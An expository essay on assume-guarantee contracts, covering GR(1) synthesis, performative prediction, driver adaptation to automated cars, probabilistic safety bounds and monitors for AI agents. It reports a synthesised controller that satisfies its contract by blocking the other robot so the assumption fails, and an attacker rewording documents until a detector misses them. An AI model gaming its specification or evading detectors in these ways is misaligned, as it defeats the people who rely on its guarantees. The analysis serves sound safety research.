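The system can satisfy the contract by never granting a request. After its first request, the environment violates the second part of the assumption if it makes another and the first part if it never does. The assumption fails either way, so the contract does not require the system to meet its guarantee.

The usual algorithm for GR(1) specifications closes this loophole because it takes the order of violations into account, and here the system would break its guarantee one step after the first request, before the assumption fails. But if the guarantee requires only that every request eventually gets a grant, there is no step at which the system has broken it, so the system can again exploit the loophole by never granting.

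*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows an existing synthesis tool, slugs, producing this kind of behaviour. In its example, two robots share a maze of six cells. Walls separate the upper and lower cells on the left and on the right, so the robots can move between rows only through the middle.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | Goal of robot 1 | Passage | Goal of robot 2 |
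| Lower row | Goal of robot 2, which starts here | Passage | Goal of robot 1, which starts here |

The tool has to find a strategy by which robot 1 keeps visiting both of its goals. Robot 2 belongs to the environment. If it parked in the passage, robot 1 could never get through, so the contract assumes that robot 2 also keeps visiting both of its goals. This assumption is enough to make the task possible. Robot 1 can wait until robot 2 has gone up, enter the passage, wait until robot 2 has reached its upper goal, and then go up itself. The return trip works the same way.

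The strategy that slugs produced is much simpler. Robot 1 waits until robot 2 has gone up, then moves to the lower left cell and stays there forever. Robot 2 can no longer reach its lower goal, so the assumption is false, and robot 1 never has to visit its own upper goal. If robot 2 doesn't set off immediately, robot 1 parks in the passage instead.

Majumdar and colleagues tried five mazes of this type, with up to 20 rows or 63 columns, and the standard algorithm returned a blocking strategy every time. Blocking also takes fewer states. In the maze with 20 rows it needed 64, while a strategy that let both robots reach their goals needed 5,799.

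### Leaving the environment a way to succeed

Their remedy is an extra requirement called non-conflictingness: at every point, the environment must still have a way to meet its liveness assumption. Let M be the set of runs that are possible when the component follows its strategy, and let pre(X) be the set of all finite beginnings of the runs in X. The requirement is then

pre(M) = pre(M ∩ A)

Every finite play must be the beginning of some infinite play in which the assumption holds. Once robot 1 has parked for good in the lower left cell, no continuation takes robot 2 back to that cell, so the strategy from slugs doesn't meet this requirement.

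No choice of guarantee can impose this requirement. M satisfies a contract when each of its runs does, so any subset of those runs satisfies it too. Non-conflictingness, however, depends on which other runs are possible. For example, a recorded run might show robot 2 staying at its upper goal for ever while robot 1 stands in the lower left cell. Robot 1's strategy is acceptable if it would have moved away as soon as robot 2 started back, but not if it would have stayed. The recording is the same in both cases, so a monitor that sees only this run can't distinguish them.

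Even with the extra requirement, the worst-case number of operations grows with the square of the number of states, as it does for the standard algorithm, provided the new algorithm handles whole sets of states at once. In the experiments the new algorithm was about ten times slower, taking 201 s for the maze with 20 rows, compared with 21 s for the standard one. Part of the slowdown comes from solving a harder problem. When robot 2 could jump over robot 1, so that blocking was impossible, the new algorithm took 163 s and the standard one 37 s, and they returned strategies of similar size.

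Majumdar and colleagues point out that their definition has a weakness because it treats the environment as completely flexible. Suppose that robot 2 has gone up but must return to the lower left cell to recharge before it can go on to its upper goal. Robot 1 is standing in the passage until robot 2 reaches that goal, so each waits for the other forever. The strategy still counts as non-conflicting, because in the model robot 2 could have gone on to its goal without recharging. So the test helps only if the real environment can use the ways of meeting the assumption that the strategy leaves open, and a person or an institution may be able to use few of them.

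*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) goes further and ranks systems by how well they combine the guarantee with the assumption. In its example, an IT company promises that whenever a customer's computer breaks, it will eventually deliver a new one or send a technician who repairs it and brings free printing supplies. The contract assumes that every traffic blockade on the way to the customer eventually clears, but does not mention that the company can block the road itself.

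| What the company does | When is the guarantee met? | Can the assumption still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the road and does nothing else | Only if the assumption holds, which it never does | No |
| Leaves the road open and sends a technician with supplies | If the assumption holds | Yes |
| Blocks the road and keeps delivering new computers | Always | No |
| Leaves the road open and keeps delivering new computers | Always | Yes |

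All four satisfy the plain contract. The last row is the best and the first is the worst, but the second and third are incomparable, because one favours the environment and the other favours the guarantee. The synthesis procedure finds a controller at the highest level it can reach. If the environment's later behaviour makes a higher level possible, the controller moves up to it. For specifications in unrestricted temporal logic, the procedure takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, the same as ordinary synthesis.

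A designer could also avoid the problem before synthesis by accepting only assumptions that the environment can meet whatever the system does. To test the assumptions, the designer swaps the roles and checks whether the environment has a strategy for meeting them. Chatterjee and colleagues imposed the same condition on the assumptions they computed. Bloem and colleagues call the condition rather strong. The maze, for example, fails the check because robot 1 can park on robot 2's goal, even though a good strategy exists for both robots.

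Another family of methods designs strategies for the component and its environment together. This is sensible if the environment is another program from the same firm. If the environment is people, it amounts to proposing a strategy to them and assuming they will adopt it because they have nothing to gain by doing otherwise. Somebody would have to validate that assumption too.

All these methods need a model of how the component can affect its environment. Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer mention a flight stabiliser that adds small forces to the pilot's and guarantees little jitter, provided that the pilot's inputs are well behaved. Those forces partly determine the pilot's inputs, so a synthesised stabiliser could satisfy its contract by provoking the pilot into violating the assumption. To rule this out, the designers would have to describe how pilots react to the stabiliser.

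### Predictions that change what they predict

A system can also make its assumptions false without any strategy for doing so. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions influence the outcomes they predict. If a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, that rate makes default more likely.

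In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution D. Here they come from D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. An assumption about the data that was true before deployment can therefore be false afterwards. The usual response is to collect new data and retrain:

θₜ₊₁ = the model with the lowest expected loss on D(θₜ)

where the loss measures how wrong the predictions are. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model, so that it is the best model for the data that it produces itself.

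One of the paper's examples involves a biased coin, but it is easier to follow as a loan with invented numbers. Suppose that applicants fall into two groups of equal size. At a uniform interest rate, 70% of the risky group and 30% of the safe group would default. The model predicts a default probability of 0.5 + θ for the risky group and 0.5 − θ for the safe one, and the bank sets its interest rates accordingly. These rates push the real probabilities further apart, to 0.5 ± (0.2 + εθ), where ε says how strongly people respond to the model. With ε = 0.2, the risky group behaves as follows:

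| Model | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults once the bank uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the old data, θ = 0.2 | 70% | 74% |
| Retrained once, θ = 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% |
| Retrained twice, θ = 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% |
| Stable, θ = 0.25 | 75% | 75% |

Each round of retraining sets θ to 0.2 + 0.2θ, so the stable point is 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25, and the distance to it shrinks by a factor of five each time.

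For the general case, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can move for a given change in the model. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the average distance the data would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. The constant γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model, and β is an upper bound on how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, so if this is below 1, repeated rounds converge to the same model from any starting point.

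Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. For example, suppose a navigation app predicts the probability that a road will be congested. When the prediction is below one half, drivers take the road and congest it. Otherwise they avoid it and it stays clear. A model trained on congested days predicts congestion, so drivers avoid the road. The next model, trained on clear days, predicts a clear road, so drivers congest it again. This cycle never ends because no prediction is stable. Retraining can also fail when the response is less abrupt. Perdomo and colleagues drop each condition of the theorem in turn and give a counterexample.

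Stability is also a weaker guarantee than it may seem. The stable model in the loan example is perfectly calibrated, but five percentage points of the defaults it predicts in the risky group come from the bank's own interest rates. It is also not the most accurate model, since the average squared error is lowest at θ = 0.2/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.33. That model predicts 83% defaults in the risky group when the true figure is 77%, yet its error on individual borrowers is slightly lower because it pushes the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes outcomes easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and the most accurate models are close together if ε is small and the loss is well behaved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the stable model can be arbitrarily worse.

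### How road users respond to automated vehicles

Self-driving cars change the traffic around them, and some of the change is measurable. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares 706 cases in which a human driver cut in ahead of a Waymo car with 3,172 in which one cut in ahead of another human driver nearby. The cases come from recordings made by the vehicles of Waymo, a driverless taxi company.

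| | Ahead of the Waymo car | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

The medians still differed when the researchers compared only cars travelling at similar speeds. They suggest that some drivers exploit the car's caution, while others have correctly learned that it brakes smoothly and reliably.

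This is suggestive but does not show that deployment changed anyone's behaviour. The study has no recordings from before the Waymo cars arrived, and the very short gaps were less common ahead of the Waymo cars. In 91% of the cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car, the gap was not closing when the other car entered the lane, which makes a short gap less dangerous than it sounds. Alhuraish and colleagues also acknowledge that the Waymo car keeps a longer distance from the vehicle ahead, which may create the space for such cut-ins.

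They advise adding at least 2 m to the car's safety buffer. But the 2 m is based on how drivers respond to the present buffer, and drivers may cut in more often if it is longer. De Gelder and Op den Camp's procedure, which uses driving data to estimate which cut-ins are foreseeable, has the same problem. If the data come only from human-driven traffic, they may describe conditions that no longer hold once the automated car joins it.

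Other findings vary with the setting. According to *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025), one earlier study found that drivers behaved differently around automated vehicles only when they could recognise them, and another found that drivers followed automated vehicles at shorter time gaps. Pedestrians, by contrast, described themselves as more cautious in front of automated vehicles than ordinary ones in all but one scenario of a survey reported in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (2025), though they may behave differently on the street. Drivers using partial automation also adapt. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* cites four-week field trials, with systems from 2017, in which drivers became more likely over time to be distracted or take their hands off the wheel.

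The clearest evidence of change over time comes from a simulator. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, programmed an automated car to slow down the human driver beside it. The car predicted each reaction by assuming the driver would choose the best response for their own score, and it treated every encounter as the first. Participants met the car 36 times, at intersections and roundabouts and on a highway. The 45 online participants chose from a menu whether to yield or pass, and another 10 people drove with a steering wheel and pedals.

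At first people yielded to the car, but by the last encounters the online participants yielded less often and the drivers made more progress along the road. The one exception was the online roundabout, where people had rarely yielded in the first place. The drivers had practised alone until they reached expert-level scores, so they probably had not merely become better at driving. The assumption "if the car merges, the driver slows down" was therefore roughly true at the start, and the car's repeated merging made it false. The participants were playing for points against a car designed to hold them up, so real drivers may adapt more slowly, or differently.

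### Assuming a response

A designer who knows that the environment will react can write the reaction into the assumption. Many response rules are ordinary formulas. For example, the assumption that Chatterjee's algorithm produced for the payroll program said that if the program keeps submitting orders, the bank keeps crediting them. A formula like this can capture a reaction within a single run. It cannot capture what Perdomo and colleagues call D(θ), because the way drivers behave around a car may depend on its whole policy and on how many such cars they have met. The assumption then becomes a function of the component, A(M), and the test becomes

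M ∩ A(M) ⊆ G

Suppliers can then no longer work independently against a fixed assumption. Suppose a carmaker's contract assumes at most two close cut-ins an hour, which is true for a cruise controller that keeps a 20 m gap. Another supplier's controller keeps a 40 m gap and satisfies the same contract, so the rules of refinement allow the carmaker to install it instead. But if the longer gap attracts five close cut-ins an hour, the assumption is false and the proof no longer applies to the car. The carmaker therefore has to establish A(M) again for every controller it considers.

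A designer can assume less than a full response rule. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that many models of strategic behaviour specify what people want and derive their response, whereas performative prediction assumes only that the response is smooth. A bound on ε is a weaker assumption, so it is more likely to be true. But it limits only the average response, and safety often depends on the exceptions. If a change to the car shifts drivers' cut-in gaps by at most 1 m on average, one driver in ten could still cut in 10 m closer.

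Even a bound on ε is hard to validate, because it concerns how people would react to versions of the system that nobody has deployed yet. In their experiment, Perdomo and colleagues used real credit data but simulated the applicants' reactions with a formula in which each person changes their features only as far as the benefit justifies the effort. They also assume that the same model, deployed at two different times, produces the same data distribution. The participants in the driving simulator violated that assumption within 36 encounters.

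Sagheb and colleagues responded by giving the car a richer model, in which the driver adapts their strategy to the car and the way they adapt can also change. The car keeps updating its estimates of both. They tested the approach with 11 people who interacted with a drone and 20 who drove beside an automated car in a simulator. Over more than 25 encounters, the approach maintained the machine's influence on people better than existing methods did. But the designer still assumes a rule for how people's way of adapting changes, and the evidence for that rule comes from a few dozen people.

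### Revalidating after deployment

A developer can deploy the system, measure how the environment responds, and redo the proof or retrain the model, rather than predict the response in advance. But the system then affects people before anyone has confirmed its assumptions, and every update may change the environment again.

Collecting enough data can be quicker than waiting for people to adapt. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day records 10,000 hours of driving in a day. But people may take weeks or months to adapt, so measurements from the first day describe drivers who have hardly met the new version. If the developer releases an update every month, it may never measure how drivers behave once they have adapted. A trial with a few cars is quicker to run, but drivers who rarely meet an automated car have little reason to learn how it behaves.

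Repeated measurement can also require many observations. When each round uses a finite sample, the number of observations in the convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe each case. Halving the permitted error doubles the sample if there is one variable, but multiplies it by about a thousand if there are ten. Under the theorem, this many observations are enough, though fewer may be enough in practice.

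The developer also needs to know the cause of any change. One update may be enough if cut-ins become closer because a city has narrowed its lanes, but if the car's own caution is the cause, other drivers will respond to the update too. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses how to detect when a model's own predictions have caused drift in a data stream.

Institutions are harder still, because there are few of them and they may react only once. Resubmitting a held order seemed better for the payroll program than doing nothing, but that is true only if the bank doesn't react to the resubmission. If the bank's fraud software freezes any account that sends the same order ten times, waiting would have been better. The company can't estimate this response from a distribution of banks, and it can't safely test it on its own account. It could ask the bank, but the answer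 would hold only until the bank changes its software.

The small program that blocks the purchasing agent's orders above a spending limit avoids part of this difficulty, because its guarantee doesn't depend on how sellers respond. A seller's AI agent may learn that orders up to €10,000 go through and start quoting €9,900 for parts that used to cost €8,000. The limit would still hold, but any forecast of the factory's costs based on last year's quotes would no longer be accurate.

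## Can a guarantee rest on assumptions that are only probable?

Drivers usually respond when a car asks them to take over, and banks usually credit an order within a day. A plain contract cannot express "usually", because its assumption either holds for a run or fails. Probabilistic contracts let a designer state how often an assumption holds, or how often the guarantee must hold, and calculate with these figures.

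### Contracts with probabilities

Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, divide the quantities that a component does not control into two groups. Some follow a stated probability distribution, and the others may take any value. For the cruise controller, message delays could be in the first group and the leading car's movements in the second. Let ω be one complete history of the delays on a trip. A component M satisfies the contract at level β if

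P({ω : M ∩ {ω} ⊆ G ∪ ¬A}) ≥ β

So β is a lower bound on the probability of drawing delays with which M keeps the contract, however the leading car moves.

As in a plain contract, every run in which the assumption fails counts as a success. If A still requires every message to arrive within 100 ms, and messages arrive late on half of all trips, a controller that is safe only on the other half satisfies the contract at level 1. A customer who wants to know how often the guarantee itself holds should take the delay limit out of A and rely on the distribution of delays instead. That distribution is then an assumption about the network that somebody has to validate.

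Delahaye and Caillaud prove that if two components satisfy their contracts at levels β₁ and β₂, together they satisfy the composed contract at level β₁β₂. For example, levels of 0.999 and 0.99 give about 0.989. The two contracts must have separate random quantities, and neither component may control those of the other. The rule also assumes these quantities are independent, which is doubtful if one is road grip and the other is sensor error, because rain affects both.

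Other theories attach the probabilities elsewhere. Kwiatkowska, Norman, Parker and Qu (2010), in *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, write

⟨A⟩≥p M ⟨G⟩≥q

which means that in any system containing M where A holds with probability at least p, G holds with probability at least q. Given an exact probabilistic model of M, a tool can check this automatically. More recent work, such as *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) and *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026), addresses models that are not fully known.

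Nuzzo and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design*, put probabilities inside the temporal formulas. Their position matters a great deal:

P(□(delay ≤ 100 ms)) ≥ 0.999

□(P(delay ≤ 100 ms) ≥ 0.999)

The first formula allows a late message in at most one trip in 1,000. The second applies to each moment separately. If the network carries ten messages a second, the second formula allows an average of 36 late messages among the 36,000 in an hour's trip.

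### Adding up the risk

Harm occurs either while the assumption holds or while it doesn't, so

P(harm) = P(harm and A) + P(harm and ¬A) ≤ P(harm | A) + P(¬A)

The chance of harm is at most the chance of harm while the assumption holds plus the chance that the assumption fails.

Suppose a proof shows that the cruise controller breaks its safety guarantee on at most one trip in a million if all messages arrive on time. Engineers make 3,000 independent test trips and find no late message, so they can say with 95% confidence that the network is late on at most about one trip in 1,000. Adding the two bounds limits the controller's overall failure rate to about 0.001001 per trip at the same confidence, and nearly all of that comes from the network. Improving the proof's bound to one in a billion would barely change the total.

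By the union bound, the bounds add up over many trips, whether or not the failures are independent. The table shows how many clean test trips are needed for the result to be useful.

| Test trips without a late message | Bound on P(¬A) per trip | Bound on harm over 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% |

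The first row provides no information, since no probability exceeds 100%. The union bound is this high because it allows for failures that never coincide. Suppose 1,000 cars each make one trip, with a 0.1% chance of a late network message on each trip. If the cars fail independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one has a late message. If a single shared fault causes every failure, that chance is only 0.1%, but all 1,000 cars then fail together.

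### Where the estimates come from

The figure of one in 1,000 comes from the Clopper–Pearson method. With n trials and no failures, the upper bound u is the failure rate at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 3,000 this gives u ≈ 0.001, and one failure in the 3,000 trials would raise it to about 0.0016. The method requires independent trials, each with the same chance of failure as a use after deployment.

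Institutions make the first condition hard to meet. Suppose the payroll program has paid 250 employees on each of 12 paydays, and the bank credited all 3,000 orders on time. If the bank's systems either work for everybody or fail for everybody on a given day, this record contains only 12 trials, and the upper bound is 22%.

Conformal prediction takes the opposite approach. It starts with an acceptable failure rate and uses data to find a limit that the environment will exceed no more often than that. Suppose a carmaker records the takeover times of 999 drivers and sets the time budget to the 990th shortest. If the next driver comes from the same population, their time is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that they miss the budget is 1%. (If the new budget changes how quickly people respond, the old times no longer apply.)

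This assumes only that the order of the cases doesn't matter, which is slightly weaker than independence, and nothing about the shape of the distribution. But the 1% is an average over all drivers. If a tenth of them are tired and all the misses are theirs, a tired driver misses 10% of requests. The method also needs very large samples to reach very low rates. For a rate of one in a million, the carmaker would need 999,999 recorded takeovers.

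AI agents violate the conditions of both methods because each step in an agent's run depends on earlier steps. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) list statistical methods that tolerate some dependence, including a version of conformal prediction for cases whose order matters. They report that nobody has yet extended these methods to contracts covering the successive layers of an agent's safeguards.

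### Tests, proofs and assumptions in one bound

Most real arguments for safety mix several kinds of evidence. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that combines them. Each contract can rest on simulation tests, on a machine-checked proof in Lean, or on an assumption to which the user assigns a probability and a confidence. For contracts that hold with probabilities p₁ and p₂, established with confidences c₁ and c₂, the tool concludes that both hold with probability at least

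p₁ + p₂ − 1, with confidence c₁c₂

The first part is the union bound again, so it holds whether the contracts fail together or separately. The second part requires that the pieces of evidence be independent, but this assumption makes little difference at high confidence. Two pieces at 99.9% give a combined confidence of 99.8001% if they are independent and at least 99.8% if they are not.

Vin and colleagues applied the tool to a simplified emergency braking system that takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker does so if there is no rain or snow in the air. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is too, whatever the camera reports. A proof therefore covers these scenes, 35% of the total, and the tool can run all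 its simulations on the rest. The researchers also assumed, with 99.9% confidence, that full braking slows the car as required at least 99% of the time.

In the second case, a drone flies along a wall in wind. Proofs and the sensor makers' guarantees cover 53% of the scenes. The table gives lower bounds on the probability that each system meets its specification.

| | Emergency braking | Drone |
|---|---|---|
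| Conventional testing for 8 hours | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Combined evidence, 8 hours of testing | 94.59% | 99.81% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.9% |

For the drone, the combined evidence cuts the bound on failure from 0.39% to 0.19%. For the braking system, 15 minutes of testing with the combined evidence gave a better bound than eight hours without it. The braking proofs took significant time to write by hand, but an AI coding agent wrote the drone proofs in minutes. Vin and colleagues could accept the agent's proofs because Lean checks each one against a statement that the tool generates from the contract.

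The assumptions are less certain than the proofs. The tool treats the sensor makers' guarantees as certain, although the proof for 35% of the braking scenes depends on them. If those guarantees were false in 1% of those scenes, the overall bound would fall by 0.35 percentage points. Vin and colleagues wrote the program that generates the scenes, so the 35% is also their estimate of how often the weather and traffic suit the sensors. In a rainier place, the proof would cover a smaller share of scenes. They state that their results apply to the simulated system and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

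### Over an AI agent's run

Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, derive a bound for an AI agent that works in many steps. A harness is the software around the agent's model that decides whether and how to carry out each action the model proposes. They assume a proof that the harness keeps the system in a safe state as long as certain assumptions hold, for example that the model proposes only actions of the kinds the proof covers, and that tools respond within modelled limits. If εₜ bounds the chance that some assumption fails at step t, whatever has happened before, then over H steps

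P(system leaves the safe states) ≤ ε₀ + ε₁ + … + ε_{H−1}

If every assumption holds, the proof shows that the system stays safe, so a run can end in harm only if an assumption fails at some step. By the union bound, the probability of harm is at most the sum of the per-step failure probabilities, even if the failures are not independent. If an agent's assumptions fail with probability at most 1 in 1,000 at each step, the bound on harm is 5% over 50 steps, but it reaches 100% over 1,000 steps and is no longer useful.

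In the paper's tests, most of the risk in the two-term bound comes from the language model proposing actions outside the set that the proof covers. The model stayed within that set in 428 of 450 runs. None of those 428 runs had a safety violation under the full harness, which gives a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 0.7% on the violation rate when the assumption about proposals holds. The assumption failed in the other 22 runs, or 4.9%.

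Zhong and Zhu warn against setting εₜ to the frequency observed in one experiment. They also exclude failure modes that the environment model omits, because these have no known probability. The unstated assumptions that hazard analysis tries to find do not appear in the sum.

### When failures share a cause

Wrongly treating failures as independent does little harm when every part must work, as in a chain of suppliers. If two parts each work with probability 99%, the probability that both work is 98.01% if their failures are independent, and at least 98% however the failures are related. The mistake is serious when one part backs up another, as with the two sensors that both fail in fog.

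*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that removes confidential details from files and fails 10% of the time. An agent that runs it twice on the same file would cut the failure rate to 1% if the two runs failed independently. But the tool will probably miss the same detail both times, so the rate stays at 10%.

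Their monitor avoids the problem by computing the highest risk that any pattern of dependence could produce. Suppose an agent wants to send a vendor a document made from two files. The first is confidential with probability 0.9, but the agent has run it through the removal tool. The second is confidential with probability 0.2. If all these events are independent, the chance of a leak is

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272

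In the worst case, the tool's failures, which have a probability of 0.1, all fall on confidential files and never coincide with a confidential second file. The chance of a leak is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A company that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would block this action only under the worst-case calculation.

For longer runs, calculating the exact worst case takes too long, so the monitor computes a slightly higher bound that is faster to obtain. On 197 sequences of shell commands, it blocked every action whose worst-case risk exceeded a 20% limit, while a method that assumed independence blocked 60% of them. Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the probabilities at random and used the exact worst case as the correct answer, so the test measures how well the monitor calculates, not how many real leaks it would stop. They also found that on long runs with many merged files, the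 bound can reach 1 even when each initial probability is tiny.

Bensalem and colleagues consider an agent with three layers of safeguards, which check its plan, the conditions it will act in, and its movements or other actions. All three must work. If a single language model underlies several layers, one mistake may make them fail together. Suppose all three fail together on 10% of runs and never fail otherwise, so the system is safe 90% of the time. The simplest lower bound uses only each layer's own success rate and gives 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2, or 70%, which is valid but too pessimistic.

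The paper's second formula adds to the simple bound the probability that each pair of layers fails together. Here that gives 0.7 + 0.3, or 100%, which is wrong. The simple bound subtracts the shared failure three times when it should subtract it once, so the correction should add it back twice, but the formula adds it back three times. Adding the probabilities for any two of the three pairs always gives a valid bound, and here it gives the exact answer.

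### The estimate has an assumption too

Every estimate of P(¬A) assumes that deployment will resemble the trials. Write R for this condition. Then

P(harm) ≤ P(harm | A) + P(¬A | R) + P(¬R)

If the engineers think there is one chance in 50 that their test trips were unrepresentative, the third term is 0.02, which is twenty times the second and 20,000 times the first. They could look for evidence about R, perhaps from how well test results predicted the performance of earlier models. But that evidence is useful only if the new car resembles the earlier ones, which is a further assumption. As with the chain of suppliers, the designers eventually have to accept a condition that nothing in the calculation supports.

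One response is to calculate the worst case over a set of possible distributions. Suppose no kind of situation is more than five times as common in deployment as in the trials. The failure rate can then be at most five times as high, so a rate of one in 1,000 in the trials means at most one in 200 in deployment. This replaces R with a weaker assumption, which is more likely to be true. But somebody has to choose the factor of five, and no factor covers a situation that never occurred in the trials.

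Another response is to keep updating the estimate, but engineers who recalculate an ordinary 95% bound every day and stop when it looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. ScenicProver avoids this by fixing the number of tests in advance. Bensalem and colleagues favour anytime-valid methods, whose bounds are wider but remain correct however often someone checks them. They also point out that replacing an agent's language model invalidates the old estimates. A developer who replaces the model every month needs 3,000 new independent trials each month to maintain a bound of one in 1,000.

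Updating also works only for failures that somebody detects. A silent failure is recorded as a success, so a monitor with a faulty clock would make the network look more reliable.

### Opponents have no fixed failure rate

Suppose a detector misses confidential information in one document in 1,000. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can reword a document until it passes. If each rewording independently has a one in 1,000 chance of passing, 3,000 attempts give the attacker a 95% chance of finding one that does. The attacker can then reuse that version, which the detector will miss 100% of the time. The designer's test may have been sound, but it measured the miss rate on ordinary documents.

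Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore assume that attackers cannot influence when tools fail. They suggest justifying this either by letting only trusted inputs reach the tool or by using a tool that resists the changes an attacker can make. They don't test the assumption. Their worst-case calculation covers every way the failures could coincide, but it takes each tool's failure rate as given.

A seller in the purchasing agent's market can also build up a good record on purpose. It might deliver 3,000 small orders as quoted and then cheat on the first large one. Conformal prediction fails here too, because it assumes that the order of the cases doesn't matter, while the seller chooses when to cheat.

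### Is a rough probability better than none?

Bensalem and colleagues prefer yes-or-no guarantees where these are achievable. For a system that includes a language model, they argue, the model's randomness and an imperfectly observed environment make probabilities the right target. Anyone who relies on a plain contract's guarantee without qualification implicitly treats P(¬A) as zero. Giving even a poor estimate, such as one in 1,000, is more honest. An estimate also shows where further work would help, which in the cruise example is on the network rather than the proof.

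People may quote the number without its conditions, so a regulator who reads "94.59%" may not learn that it applies to scenes from a simulator and depends on the sensor makers' claims being true. Zhong and Zhu make the related point that people should not conflate a proof within a correctly specified environment with a low observed failure rate, because they are different forms of evidence.

The two-term bound also treats every failure of the assumption as harmful, which is often too pessimistic. The exact expression is

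P(harm) = P(A) × P(harm | A) + P(¬A) × P(harm | ¬A)

If a fallback prevents harm in nine out of ten cases where the network is late, a network failure rate of one in 1,000 adds one in 10,000 to the risk of harm. Because 3,000 clean trips contain no late messages, the engineers would have to delay messages deliberately to test the fallback.

This expression is useful even when nobody can estimate P(¬A), because the chance of harm is at most the larger of P(harm | A) and P(harm | ¬A). For example, if harm means losing more than the purchasing agent's spending limit on one order, the limit makes both probabilities zero.

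## Can systems from different makers rely on each other's contracts?

The spending limit protects the factory without any assumption about the seller. To get the right parts on time, though, the factory has to rely on the seller, who, unlike the weather, can sign a contract. In the cruise control example, a network supplier's contract discharged the controller's assumption about delay, so nobody had to estimate how often messages arrive late. The network did not depend on the controller in return. Firms that trade usually depend on each other, so the reasoning can become circular.

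### When each relies on the other

Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, use two tiny programs to show that such a circle is sound in some cases and not in others. Program C controls an output c and keeps copying the value of d into it. Program D controls d and keeps copying c into it. Both outputs start at 0. Each program satisfies both of the contracts in its column:

| | Program C's contract | Program D's contract | When they run together |
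|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | c stays at 0 if d does | d stays at 0 if c does | Both guarantees hold |
| Eventually 1 | c is 1 at some point if d is | d is 1 at some point if c is | Both guarantees fail |

The plain algebra of contracts does not distinguish the two rows. If X is the set of runs in which c meets its guarantee and Y is the set in which d does, the contracts are (Y, X) and (X, Y), and their saturated guarantees are X ∪ ¬Y and Y ∪ ¬X. A run lies in both saturated guarantees if it meets both X and Y or neither, so the contracts allow runs in which both c and d fail to meet their guarantees.

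Misra and Chandy found a way to close this gap in 1981. Jonsson and Tsay, in *Assumption/Guarantee Specifications in Linear-Time Temporal Logic*, explain the idea: a component must have kept its guarantee up to the present step if its environment has respected the assumption up to the step before. The guarantee therefore has to hold at the start, and for every n,

if A holds through step n, then G holds through step n + 1

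This requires nothing extra of a supplier, because a component could use the looser contract to break G before the environment broke A only if it could predict that the environment would break A.

Under this reading, the "always 0" contracts support each other by induction. Both outputs are 0 at the start. If both have been 0 through step n, each contract requires its own output to be 0 at step n + 1, so both stay at 0 forever. The argument uses only the contracts, so it holds for any programs that satisfy them. The induction needs each guarantee to hold one step longer than its assumption. If the contracts required G only for as long as A held, both outputs could change to 1 in the same step without violating either contract.

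The induction does not work for "eventually 1", because there is no step at which either program first breaks its guarantee. Abadi and Lamport call these violations "sins of omission that do not occur at any particular instant". Suppose a factory promises to eventually pay if the parts eventually arrive, and a seller promises to eventually deliver the parts if the factory eventually pays. Both can wait for ever without breaking their contracts.

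A deadline turns each promise into a safety property, but it also forces one party to act first. Suppose the factory must pay by day 10 if the parts arrive by then, and the seller must deliver by day 10 if the payment arrives by then. On day 9, neither has missed a deadline. Under the rule above, both must perform on day 10 without having seen the other do so, and a cautious firm would refuse to sign. Firms usually stagger the dates instead, for example by requiring delivery within 48 hours of the order and payment within 30 days of delivery. This removes the circularity, but the seller has to extend credit.

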